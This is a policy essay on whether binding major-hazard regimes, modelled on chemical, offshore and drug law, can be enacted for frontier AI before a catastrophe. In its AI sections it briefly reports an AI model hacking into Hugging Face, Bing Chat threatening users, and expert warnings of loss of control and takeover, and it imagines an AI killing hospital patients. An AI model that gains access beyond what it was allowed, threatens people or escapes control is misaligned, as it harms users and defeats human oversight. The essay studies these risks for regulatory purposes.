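# Whether major-hazard regimes can be built for AI before a defining disaster

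## What a major-hazard regime is, and what counts as building one in advance

A major-hazard regime is a body of binding law that singles out activities whose rare failures can kill many people, or do very wide damage, at once. It requires the operator (the company legally responsible for controlling the hazard) to show that the activity is safe, and gives a regulator power to inspect and stop it. Chemical plants, offshore oil platforms and gas plants are regulated this way in many countries. Most of these regimes have a defining disaster, an accident that the rule-makers name as their reason for making the rules. Governments now have to decide whether to put the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems under such a regime, and no AI catastrophe has yet forced the decision. It therefore matters whether anyone has built a major-hazard regime before its disaster, and the answer depends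 largely on what "before" means.

Four accidents dominate the industrial record. At Flixborough in England, on 1 June 1974, a cloud of cyclohexane vapour escaped from a chemical works and exploded, killing 28 people. At Seveso in Italy, on 10 July 1976, a chemical works released a cloud containing dioxin, which contaminated about 17 square kilometres and left more than 400 local people needing treatment for chemical burns. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988, explosions and fire killed 167 men. At Longford in the Australian state of Victoria, on 25 September 1998, an explosion at a gas plant killed two workers, injured eight and cut off most of the state's gas for about two weeks. These figures come from *The evolution of process safety standards and legislation following landmark events* (Kerin, 2015), a survey by the director of a chemical engineers' safety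 centre. Longford is on the list because of the disruption it caused rather than its death toll. It affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, according to *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, a summary by the Australian disaster institute AIDR.

### Why ordinary workplace law falls short

Roderick Allison, who ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained the principles of the country's ordinary workplace law, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, in a conference address, *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* (Allison, 1995). The law sets goals and mostly leaves the methods to employers. Those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and they must do what is "reasonably practicable", so spending on safety rises with the risk.

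That works fairly well for harms that happen often. In the year to March 2026, 126 people died at work in Great Britain, most commonly in falls from height, according to a summary by the law firm Gordons LLP, *HSE publishes annual report on work-related fatal injury statistics* (2026). A regulator can count falls, see which trades have the most, and find out within a few years whether a new scaffolding rule has helped. Piper Alpha killed more people in one night than died in all those workplaces in a year, and nobody could have predicted it from annual injury figures.

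Part of the difficulty is that a long record without a disaster is weak evidence of how safe a plant is. A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year has about a 97% chance of getting through thirty years without one (0.999 to the power 30). For a plant ten times as dangerous, with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year, the figure is about 74%. Thirty years without a disaster therefore favour the safer plant by odds of only about 1.3 to 1.

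A good record on small accidents can do harm if people read it as evidence about large ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in the United States killed 15 people. A panel that investigated BP's American refineries found that the company had made real progress on personal injuries but had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were safe (quoted by CBS News). The US Department of Energy (2007), summarising the same findings, wrote of a "false sense of confidence". Slips and burns have different causes from an overfilled tower of flammable liquid, so a company can get better at preventing minor injuries while getting worse at preventing major accidents.

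If the record cannot settle the matter, major-hazard law requires the operator to provide the evidence by explaining in advance how the plant could fail and what would prevent it. For some work, the law also requires permission before it starts. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* gives the risk of "multiple fatalities from a single or linked series of events" as one reason for this.

### One regime in operation

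*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) is the law governing onshore major hazards in Britain. HSE regulates jointly with the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes HSE's place on nuclear sites.

Whether the law covers a site depends on how much of a listed substance it holds. Each substance has a lower and an upper threshold, which apply to the largest quantity likely to be on site at any one time. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for liquefied flammable gases. A site reaches the upper tier with 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984. The thresholds are crude, since a badly run site with nine tonnes of chlorine may well be more dangerous than a careful one with eleven. But operators and inspectors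 can both check them, and the duties apply without anyone having to prove that a particular site is dangerous. In its business plan for 2025–26, HSE put the number of major hazard installations at over 1,600.

Anyone who wants to build a new site must notify the regulator before construction, saying what substances it will hold, in what quantities, and what lies nearby. Before the site starts operating, they must notify the regulator again or confirm that the first notification is still accurate, usually three to four months ahead, according to HSE's *COMAH Notifications*. Every operator must also write a major accident prevention policy and run a management system to carry it out.

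Upper-tier operators must do much more, including writing a safety report, which is the onshore name for a safety case. In it, the operator argues, with evidence, that it has identified its major hazards and controls them. The report has to set out the possible accident scenarios, the measures against each, and the reliability of the equipment those measures depend on. Operators use judgement in choosing the scenarios, and commonly set some aside as too improbable to analyse further. If an operator is wrong about that, its safety case will lack a full analysis of an accident that could be disastrous. ONR's *Springfields Works* (2025) records that inspectors visited Springfields Fuels, a nuclear fuel manufacturer, in July 2025 to test its grounds for screening out certain toxic-chemical accidents by frequency, and rated the site amber.

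A new upper-tier operator may not start construction, and later may not start operation, until it has received the regulator's conclusions on its report. This is close to acceptance, the formal approval of a safety case without which an activity may not go ahead, but it is legally different. HSE must accept an offshore safety case, whereas the onshore regulator examines the report and either sends its conclusions or prohibits the operation. The onshore rule achieves most of what acceptance does, because a new operator cannot treat silence as consent, but the regulator does not formally approve the operator's argument. Sites already running when the 2015 rules began did not have to stop and wait for conclusions, and many already had reports under the 1999 rules that the new ones replaced.

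Operators must review their reports at least every five years, and sooner if an accident, a near miss or new technical knowledge warrants it. HSE therefore has a steady flow of reports to assess. In the year to March 2026, it was due to complete 186 safety-report assessments across onshore, offshore and gas sites, and completed 158 of them on time.

The law requires inspections to check whether the operator's report matches conditions on the site, and they must not depend on the operator having submitted any report. Inspectors cannot look at everything, so they rank sites by inherent hazard and past performance and visit the worst most often, a method that the COMAH Competent Authority's *Understanding COMAH* explains to operators. The regulator must prohibit an operation if its safety measures are "seriously deficient", and may prohibit it if the operator has only failed to submit a document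 on time. The operator can appeal to a tribunal. Breaking the rules is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Operators pay for their own supervision, at a rate that HSE set at £218 an hour from April 2026.

The remaining duties exist because prevention will sometimes fail. Upper-tier operators must plan for emergencies on the site and the local authority must plan for their effects outside it, and both must test their plans at least every three years. People living within range of an accident must be told what to do, without having to ask. After a major accident, the operator must tell the regulator as soon as practicable what happened, which substances were involved and how it proposes to prevent a repeat. A major accident is defined by the "serious danger" it creates, so a large release that hurts nobody can still qualify.

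This gives seven functions that serve as a checklist for any law presented as a major-hazard regime. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, arrived at nearly the same list in a treaty, *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993).

| Function | Britain's 2015 Regulations | ILO Convention 174 |
|---|---|---|
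| Defined scope | Tonnage thresholds in two tiers | Thresholds, which each country sets |
| Notification | Before construction and before operation | Operators identify and notify their own installations |
| Operator's safety case | Safety report for upper-tier sites | Safety report for every major hazard installation |
| Acceptance before operation | New sites wait for the regulator's conclusions; no formal approval | None |
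| Inspection and power to stop | Planned inspections; duty to prohibit serious deficiency | Qualified inspectors; right to suspend on imminent threat |
| Incident reporting | Prompt report, with steps against recurrence | Immediate notice, then an analysis of causes |
| Emergency planning | On-site and off-site plans, with regular tests | On-site and off-site plans |

The seven elements are not equally important. Acceptance is the one that reasonable regimes omit or weaken. A safety case and a power to stop are more basic. Even with a careful scope, a register of companies and a good system for reporting incidents, a law that lacks either is a disclosure law, under which the government learns about dangers it cannot stop.

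### What "in advance" could mean

People who say that a regime came before its disaster, or after it, often have different dates in mind. A regime passes through at least five stages:

1. Officials recognise the hazard, for instance when a government committee reports that a type of plant could kill people beyond its fence.
2. Somebody drafts rules. Australia's federal government had issued a national standard for major hazard facilities in 1996, but Kerin notes that no state had adopted it when Longford exploded two years later.
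3. A legislature or minister enacts them. Sometimes the statute is only an enabling law, which lets ministers make detailed rules later without going back to parliament. The 2015 Regulations rest on powers of this sort, some of them in the 1974 Act.
4. The rules are in force and the regulator has the staff to apply them.
5. An accident tests them.

The delay between enactment and a working regulator is easy to overlook. HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991, after Piper Alpha, with about 100 staff. Barrell (1992) reported 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, against a target of about 400 by April 1994. The new offshore safety case regulations date from 1992, but operators had until November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. Dating the regime from the regulations therefore puts its start three years earlier than dating it from the first complete set of accepted safety cases.

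An accident at a regulated site shows where the rules or their enforcement failed, but there is no record of the accidents those rules prevented. A regime judged only by its accidents will therefore look worse than it is.

Whether a regime was built in advance also depends on which disaster it is measured against. Rules that follow a disaster in the same industry and country are clearly late. Rules that follow a disaster elsewhere are harder to classify. Allison recounts that Britain extended its chemical rules in 1987, after Bhopal. The extension was late relative to Bhopal but early for any British town that might have suffered a similar disaster.

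Near misses and small accidents are common in hazardous industries. The ILO treaty defines a near miss as a sudden event that "could have escalated to a major accident" but for something that checked it. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that many of the hydrocarbon leaks caused by poor isolation of equipment on North Sea installations could become major accidents if they ignited. In June 2026 a court fined Esso £1 million over a large release of flammable gas, which HSE (2026) traced to a failure to manage corrosion identified many years earlier. If "in advance" meant before any near miss or small accident, probably no regime would qualify. The standard would also be a strange one, because a government that legislates after a near miss has learned from it without suffering a disaster. In the AI debate the hoped-for equivalent is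 a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that might move governments to act.

An invented case shows how the measures can lead to different conclusions about the same regime. A country has large battery depots. In 2001 one of them has a small fire that hurts nobody. In 2003 a depot abroad burns and kills sixty people. The country's parliament passes a depot safety law in 2005, a depot at home burns and kills thirty people in 2007, and the regulator's first inspectors start work in 2008. Parliament acted two years before the country's first depot disaster, but no inspector had visited the site before it burned. A foreign observer might add that it took sixty deaths abroad to produce the law.

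The date that matters depends on the question. For the safety of people near the depot, it is 2008, because until then nobody was checking whether the operator had changed anything. If the question is whether a legislature will bind an industry that has not yet killed anyone in its own country, the date is 2005, and the example is still useful, though the fire abroad weakens it. The argument about AI involves both questions, and a precedent that answers one may not help with the other.

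## The case that a disaster has to come first

One reading of the industrial record is that governments do not build major-hazard regimes until people have died, and that AI will be no exception. People who hold this view can accept that officials often see a hazard years ahead and that somebody usually has a draft law ready. But they think the draft will not become binding law, with a working regulator, until an accident changes the politics.

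### Why drafts stay drafts

The firms that will pay for a safety rule know roughly what it will cost them, while many of the people it protects do not know they are at risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program is an example. It requires sites holding large amounts of listed toxic or flammable chemicals to plan against accidental releases. In February 2026 the agency proposed dropping many of the program's newer requirements. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates that this would save about $235–240 million a year, about 70% of it because plants would no longer have to adopt safer technology. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, says on its page *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that more than 175 million Americans live under the threat of a chemical disaster.

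Both figures are rough, but dividing one by the other gives about $1.35 a year for each person under threat. A refinery that has to pay its share of the cost will hire a lawyer to fight it. A resident has little reason to act, because they would gain only a slightly lower chance of an accident at a site they may never have noticed. Legislators have limited time and tend to spend it on bills that many voters ask about.

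A drug law shows all this better than any chemical law does. In 1933 officials in President Franklin Roosevelt's administration drafted a replacement for the American food and drug law of 1906. David Cavers, a law professor who helped with the draft, later wrote a history of the bill, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, in which he called the five years it took to pass "a campaign of attrition". The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers attributed the press's silence largely to fear of losing advertising. Roosevelt supported the bill but thought other laws more urgent. Consumers were hard to organise, and five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to ask what had become of it.

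The opponents were numerous, although the usual account of concentrated costs would suggest a handful of big firms. One trade association claimed about 40,000 members, most of them retail druggists, and Cavers thought every member of the House had some affected business in his district. The opponents' advantage was organisation. Their associations and journals kept them informed about Congress, and nobody was doing the same for the public.

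In September and October 1937, a medicine killed more than a hundred people. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an account by a staff writer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which the law did not require. The FDA could seize the stock only because the product was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not legally have recovered it. Patients consumed about six gallons in all. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), a medical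 history, puts the deaths at 105.

The bill was already stalled in Congress when the deaths occurred. Congress passed it in June 1938, about eight months later. By then it was easier to see whom the law would protect. A mother had written to Roosevelt describing how her daughter died, and newspapers and radio stations across the country had warned people about the drug. The head of the FDA, who had been pressing for a new law for years, could now cite the deaths that the old one had allowed.

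The deaths changed what the law contained as well as when it passed. Cavers thought that a licensing system would have protected consumers much better than the 1933 draft, but that Congress would never have accepted one. After the elixir, Congress added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. That is close to a safety case, though at first a company could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within a set time. Congress did not require explicit approval until 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe. Ballentine notes that the 1962 bill, too, was already pending when the disaster came.

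### Windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a general account of this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, so experts may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power is looking for one. A "policy window" is a short period in which the three come together and a proposal can pass, usually because someone who has been promoting it attaches it to a problem that politicians suddenly care about.

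A focusing event, a sudden harmful event that puts a problem on the public agenda, can open a policy window. Kingdon wrote, in a passage quoted in *During Disaster* (2021), that problems "need a little push" to get attention, and that a crisis can provide it. But he did not claim that a disaster must come first. Elections, a new administration, or the expiry of an existing law can also open a window, and he found that a disaster rarely puts a subject on the agenda unaided.

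Thomas Birkland tested the idea in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led mainly to discussion of how to reduce the damage next time, and hurricanes to discussion of relief for the victims. According to a student summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, he attributed the difference to a broader and more united group of people already working on earthquakes. If he was right, the kind of law that follows a disaster depends on more than the number of deaths, and a disaster in a field where nobody has prepared a proposal may produce little beyond compensation.

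Birkland's definition of a focusing event also covers events that reveal the possibility of greater harm in future. Some near misses would therefore qualify, so his theory does not strictly require a disaster either. In a later workshop paper, Birkland (2018) argued that Kingdon's original concept was too broad. He was also cautious about the idea that events clarify what the real problem is, but they certainly give advocates better rhetorical material for the policies they favour.

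Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, studied the 1938 drug law. They describe the belief that regulation follows tragedy as common among scholars and as a rival to "capture" theory, in which industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. The two theories predict that different groups will be pushing for a law when it passes. Knowing that a law followed a disaster isn't enough to tell which theory is right, because an industry that has just had a disaster may want rules to win back its customers.

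Bennear (2014), in *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret*, gave the name "policy regret" to the pattern in which there is little public pressure for reform before an extreme event and a great deal after it. Her examples were the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. With the historian Edward Balleisen and others, she later co-edited *Policy Shock* (2017), on how rich democracies responded to such crises. The responses ranged from tighter standards and reorganised agencies to cosmetic measures that hid inaction, so a disaster does not guarantee a working regime. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014) describes crises as "one type of trigger" for regulation, rather than the only one, and gives examples going back to nineteenth-century mining and railway accidents.

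### American chemical law after Bhopal

American chemical law is probably the best industrial evidence that a disaster has to come first, because two disasters preceded two laws and the second law was much stronger than the first.

In December 1984 a chemical leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal. The company made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of a different chemical sent more than a hundred people to hospital in August 1985. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. It made companies report what hazardous chemicals they held and released, and made states set up local committees to plan for emergencies. It did not make operators show that their plants were safe, so on the checklist of seven functions it counts as a disclosure law with some emergency planning.

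In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990 then required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules for preventing chemical accidents. OSHA issued its process-safety standard in February 1992, requiring companies to analyse the hazards of their processes and manage them systematically. EPA's Risk Management Program followed in 1996 and covered the danger to people outside the site. A site that holds more than a threshold quantity of a regulated chemical must work out its worst-case release, run a prevention programme, prepare for emergencies and send EPA a plan. EPA does not have to approve the plan before the site operates.

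Disclosure requirements followed a foreign disaster, and duties to control the hazard followed a domestic one. That fits the theory, but these are only two cases, and the second fits less well than it seems to. Congress had failed to revise the Clean Air Act throughout the 1980s. It succeeded in 1990 partly because a new president, George H. W. Bush, wanted a law on smog and acid rain, and the chemical-accident sections were a small part of a very large bill. In Kingdon's terms, an election did much to open the policy window. EPA also cites a Senate committee report of 20 December 1989 that already explained how the two agencies should avoid duplicating each other's work. The report came only eight weeks after the Phillips explosion, which suggests that much of the thinking predated the explosion. Phillips may have strengthened provisions that were already on their way.

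The process was also slow. Congress gave EPA until November 1993 to issue its rule, but the agency took until June 1996, and companies then had three years to comply. The full set of duties therefore did not apply until more than fourteen years after Bhopal.

### The selection problem

Most of this evidence comes from starting with a law and looking back for a disaster. That is a weak test, because in an old and dangerous industry the search will nearly always find one.

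If serious accidents in an industry happened at random, about once every ten years, and legislators passed laws on unrelated dates, about 63% of those laws (1 − e⁻¹) would still have an accident in the ten years before them. If accidents abroad also counted, and one happened somewhere in the world every three years on average, 81% of the laws would have an accident in the previous five years. So a list of laws that each passed shortly after a disaster is roughly what one would expect even if disasters had no influence.

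Lawmakers' own accounts do not fully settle whether a disaster led to a law. A minister introducing a safety bill has good reason to mention the most recent disaster, whether or not it prompted the bill. A regime's defining disaster is open to the same doubt, because the people who made the regime chose which disaster to treat as defining.

A fair test would need two other groups of cases. One is disasters that were not followed by a major-hazard regime. In April 1947 ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded aboard a ship at Texas City, Texas, and set off fires and further explosions in the port. The disaster killed nearly 600 people and remains the deadliest industrial accident in American history. Congress compensated victims in 1955 but created no major-hazard regime for chemical plants. That took four more decades, and by then lawmakers cited different disasters. Texas City killed more people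 than Flixborough, Piper Alpha and Phillips combined, so a disaster's size isn't enough to produce a regime.

The other group is laws passed without a preceding disaster. These are easy to miss because people seldom write books about laws that have no disaster behind them. One clear example would disprove the claim that a disaster is always necessary, but it would take more to show that disasters make little difference.

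The 1938 drug law is better evidence than a simple before-and-after pairing, because the same bill was in Congress for more than four years without passing and then passed within months of the elixir deaths. That is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Cavers, who was there, wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". Companies that depended on consumers' goodwill were afraid to be seen killing the bill, so they worked to weaken it instead. On his account, the United States would have had a new drug law without the elixir, possibly a bit later and probably without the requirement to prove safety first. This supports the more modest claim that disasters make laws pass sooner and make them stronger.

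### What became of the rules after West

On 17 April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. On 1 August President Barack Obama signed an executive order on chemical safety. EPA published the resulting changes to the Risk Management Program on 13 January 2017, a week before a new president took office. Some companies would have to hire outside auditors after an accident, look for its root causes, and consider safer technology. EPA did not add ammonium nitrate to its list of regulated substances. Officials used this policy window for measures they already favoured, much as Kingdon would have expected.

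The new rules did not last. EPA paused key provisions and many never took effect, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing. In December 2019 EPA rescinded most of the new prevention requirements. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, it restored many of them and added more. The proposal of February 2026 would undo much of that. According to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), another law firm's note, existing plants would no longer have to analyse safer technologies, and companies would no longer have to record why they had rejected a safety recommendation. The proposal would also either remove the 2024 rule's requirement for outside audits or limit it to plants that have had two accidents in five years.

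The public sent in about 31,000 comments, and the law firm expected a final rule in late 2026. In October, the Office of Management and Budget's list of pending federal rules still listed the rule as a proposal.

EPA's main argument is that no specific data show that the requirements in question have reduced accidental releases or would do so. For rare disasters, such data would take decades to collect under any rule. EPA had hardly any chance to collect them here, because many of the 2017 requirements never took effect and most of the 2024 ones were not due to apply until 2027. A regulator that demands this kind of proof will almost never find it for a major-hazard rule, even a good one.

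Accidents have continued throughout. Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 at covered sites since 2004, with 113 deaths. That is about five deaths a year, spread over many places, and few of the accidents became national news. In May 2026, 50,000 people had to evacuate because a chemical tank in greater Los Angeles was at risk of exploding, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*, a commentary against the proposal. EPA did not withdraw the proposal. This suggests that even a frightening near miss can leave a government's plans unchanged.

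Two details of this history count against the disaster-first view. First, according to EPA, the 2024 rule came from an executive order on climate and environmental justice that President Biden signed on his first day in office. The agency tightened a major-hazard regime because of an election, just as it had loosened it after the previous one. Second, the 1996 core of the program has survived these changes. The 1990 Act requires a hazard assessment, a prevention program and an emergency plan, so no administration can abolish them without Congress. The changes made after West rested only on an agency's rule, and the next administration could reverse them. How long rules last may depend less on disasters than on whether a legislature has written them into statute.

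### What the theory predicts for AI

A few large companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They know what regulation would cost them, while the harm from a catastrophe would be spread across nearly everyone. If the disaster-first view is right, governments will write drafts, hold hearings and pass the less demanding parts of a regime, such as disclosure and incident reporting, but they will not require a safety case backed by a power to stop the activity. After a disaster they will act within months, using whatever proposals exist by then, and the rules will fit that accident better than the next one. A new government will be able to reverse anything that rests on an executive order or an agency's rule after the next election.

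A single law could refute the strict version. It would have to require AI companies to make a safety case, let a regulator stop them, and be in force, with staff to apply it, in a country where no AI disaster had prompted it. A disclosure law would not be enough, because the theory allows for those, and neither would an enabling law that ministers had never used. An industrial regime that met the same standard before its first disaster would refute the general claim, though a defender could still argue that AI is a harder case.

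The modest version, that disasters bring laws forward and make them stronger, is harder to refute and more likely to be true. A single AI law passed before a disaster would not overturn it, but it would be evidence against it if several governments adopted strong regimes at about the same rate whether or not a disaster had just occurred.

Either test works only if people agree beforehand on what counts as a disaster. There will always be some alarming AI incident in the year or two before any AI law, and a defender of the theory could call it a disaster after the law passed. Setting a threshold now, in deaths or damage, would prevent that. If an AI law then passed after a serious scare that fell below the threshold, it would count against the claim that a disaster has to come first, even if the scare had helped the law pass.

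## The cases for and against regulating AI before serious harm

The disaster-first view is a prediction about what governments will do, so people who accept it can still disagree about what governments should do. Some want binding safety rules for AI now, because the first serious disaster may be too large to recover from. Others expect rules written this early to be bad, so they would rather wait for evidence of harm or make society better at absorbing it.

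### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, a council can keep a planned chlorine plant away from a school by choosing another site, but once both are built, it has to pay to move one of them.

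Because Collingridge thought governments usually could not foresee the harm, he advised them to prefer technologies and policies that stay easy to correct, rather than always to act early. Some kinds of AI are hard to correct. Companies release some models as "open-weight", which means that anyone can download a copy and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

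That report, which more than 100 experts helped to produce after a summit of governments in 2023, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Collingridge expected the knowledge to become available eventually, but researchers may finish studying one generation of AI models only after companies have replaced it.

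The report's assessment aged quickly. According to the report, whose evidence stops at December 2025, AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. By the middle of 2026, an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Gardels in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. One hack falls well short of permanent loss of control, but a minister still relying on the February assessment would have been planning for weaker systems than the ones companies already had.

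Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a particular policy. Their contributors include leading figures on both sides of the argument, who could agree on a summary of the evidence and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

### The case for acting early

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks time is already short. Gardels quotes him describing a "loss-of-control transition", after which AI systems are capable enough to achieve their objectives whether or not people share them. Russell thinks an earlier transition also matters and is much harder to notice. It comes when there is less time left before loss of control than people need to learn how to prevent it. Most people he talks to believe it has already happened. If they are right, every year spent waiting for evidence makes the shortfall worse.

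Russell also described a conversation with the head of an AI company, whom he did not name. This chief executive expected no effective government action until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and regarded that as the best case, because the alternative was that governments never step in and a bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe follows. This opinion is the executive's, although Gardels attributes to Russell the belief that only a disaster can save us. Russell wants governments to act before a disaster. At a conference in Delhi in early 2026, he urged them to "set acceptable levels of risk" for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks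 a Chernobyl-style AI catastrophe is only a matter of time.

The main argument for acting early is that a country can learn from a disaster only if it survives, and the first AI disaster may be unrecoverable. After Flixborough and Piper Alpha, Britain could still hold inquiries and change the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survivable AI disasters would happen once every five years on average and unrecoverable ones once every fifty. If they happened independently and at steady rates, the chance that the first disaster would be unrecoverable is about 1 in 11 (0.02 ÷ 0.22). On these numbers a survivable disaster would probably come first, which is the executive's best case, but a 1-in-11 chance of an unrecoverable one is far more than any chemical regulator would accept. The rates may also change, because more capable models could make unrecoverable disasters more common.

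Paul Christiano, who used to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He gave this estimate in an interview published in November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

People might learn nothing even from a survivable disaster. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, so the persuading has to come first, whether or not a disaster follows.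 Birkland's contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes also suggests that preparation matters.

Some campaigners also think that chemical plants are the wrong comparison. They argue that a factory explosion never threatened the ministers who had failed to regulate the factory, whereas an AI that escaped control could kill ministers along with everyone else, so ministers would have a personal reason to act in advance. But this would only motivate ministers who already believed in the danger, and past disasters led to regulation in large part by convincing people that a danger was real.

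Another problem with demanding evidence is that AI companies hold much of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent can use the documents in court. A government could wait a very long time for such records unless the law requires companies to keep them.

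Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more proof about AI with those that the tobacco industry and its allies made in the 1960s. The comparison is unfair in one respect. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes, and people can point that out in good faith.

Their proposal is fairly modest. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. Ignorance about the risks may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those produce the missing information. They list 15 aims, such as registering frontier models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, and reporting serious incidents. Of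 the seven functions of a major-hazard regime, the list covers notification, incident reporting and a good part of the safety case. It doesn't include acceptance or the power to stop, so a country that adopted only these 15 aims would have only a disclosure law.

Supporters of regulating AI before serious harm include a former safety lead at OpenAI, who called for governments to regulate AI like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before a release (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

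### The case for waiting, or for building resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument against regulating before harm occurs in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which means preventing a danger before it does harm, from resilience, which means coping with harm and recovering from it. He argued that people mostly learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If a government forbids a trial until somebody proves it harmless, it loses whatever the trial would have taught. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works for predictable dangers, but he objected to spending heavily on dangers people could only guess at, when the same resources would help them deal with whatever went wrong.

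Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, but only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it. They argue that rules made in advance suit AI badly because a system's risks are so hard to identify before people use it.

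Their example is a fraudster who uses AI to write a deceptive email. The model has no information about whether the message is for marketing or theft, so a rule about the model will either block honest users or miss the crime. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they also work against fraud that doesn't involve AI. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a technology policy commentary from Truth on the Market, argues more generally that AI is plainly risky, and that the harder question is where the risk arises and whether a proposed rule addresses it there.

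This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor jobs before anybody trusts it with important ones. The Hugging Face hack is a problem for that expectation, because a system can hack its way to access that nobody gave it. They could fairly answer that stronger security at the target is still the right defence. But the company that built the model could also have prevented the hack, and a rule about testing and containing models would have applied to it.

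Critics of early regulation also worry that requiring a licence to build or release a powerful model would leave fewer companies able to do so. More products would then depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that governments also have incentives to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. The disaster-first view also relies on the political influence of such groups. Companies organised enough to block a rule can also shape one, so a government that does legislate early may produce a law that mainly keeps out new competitors.

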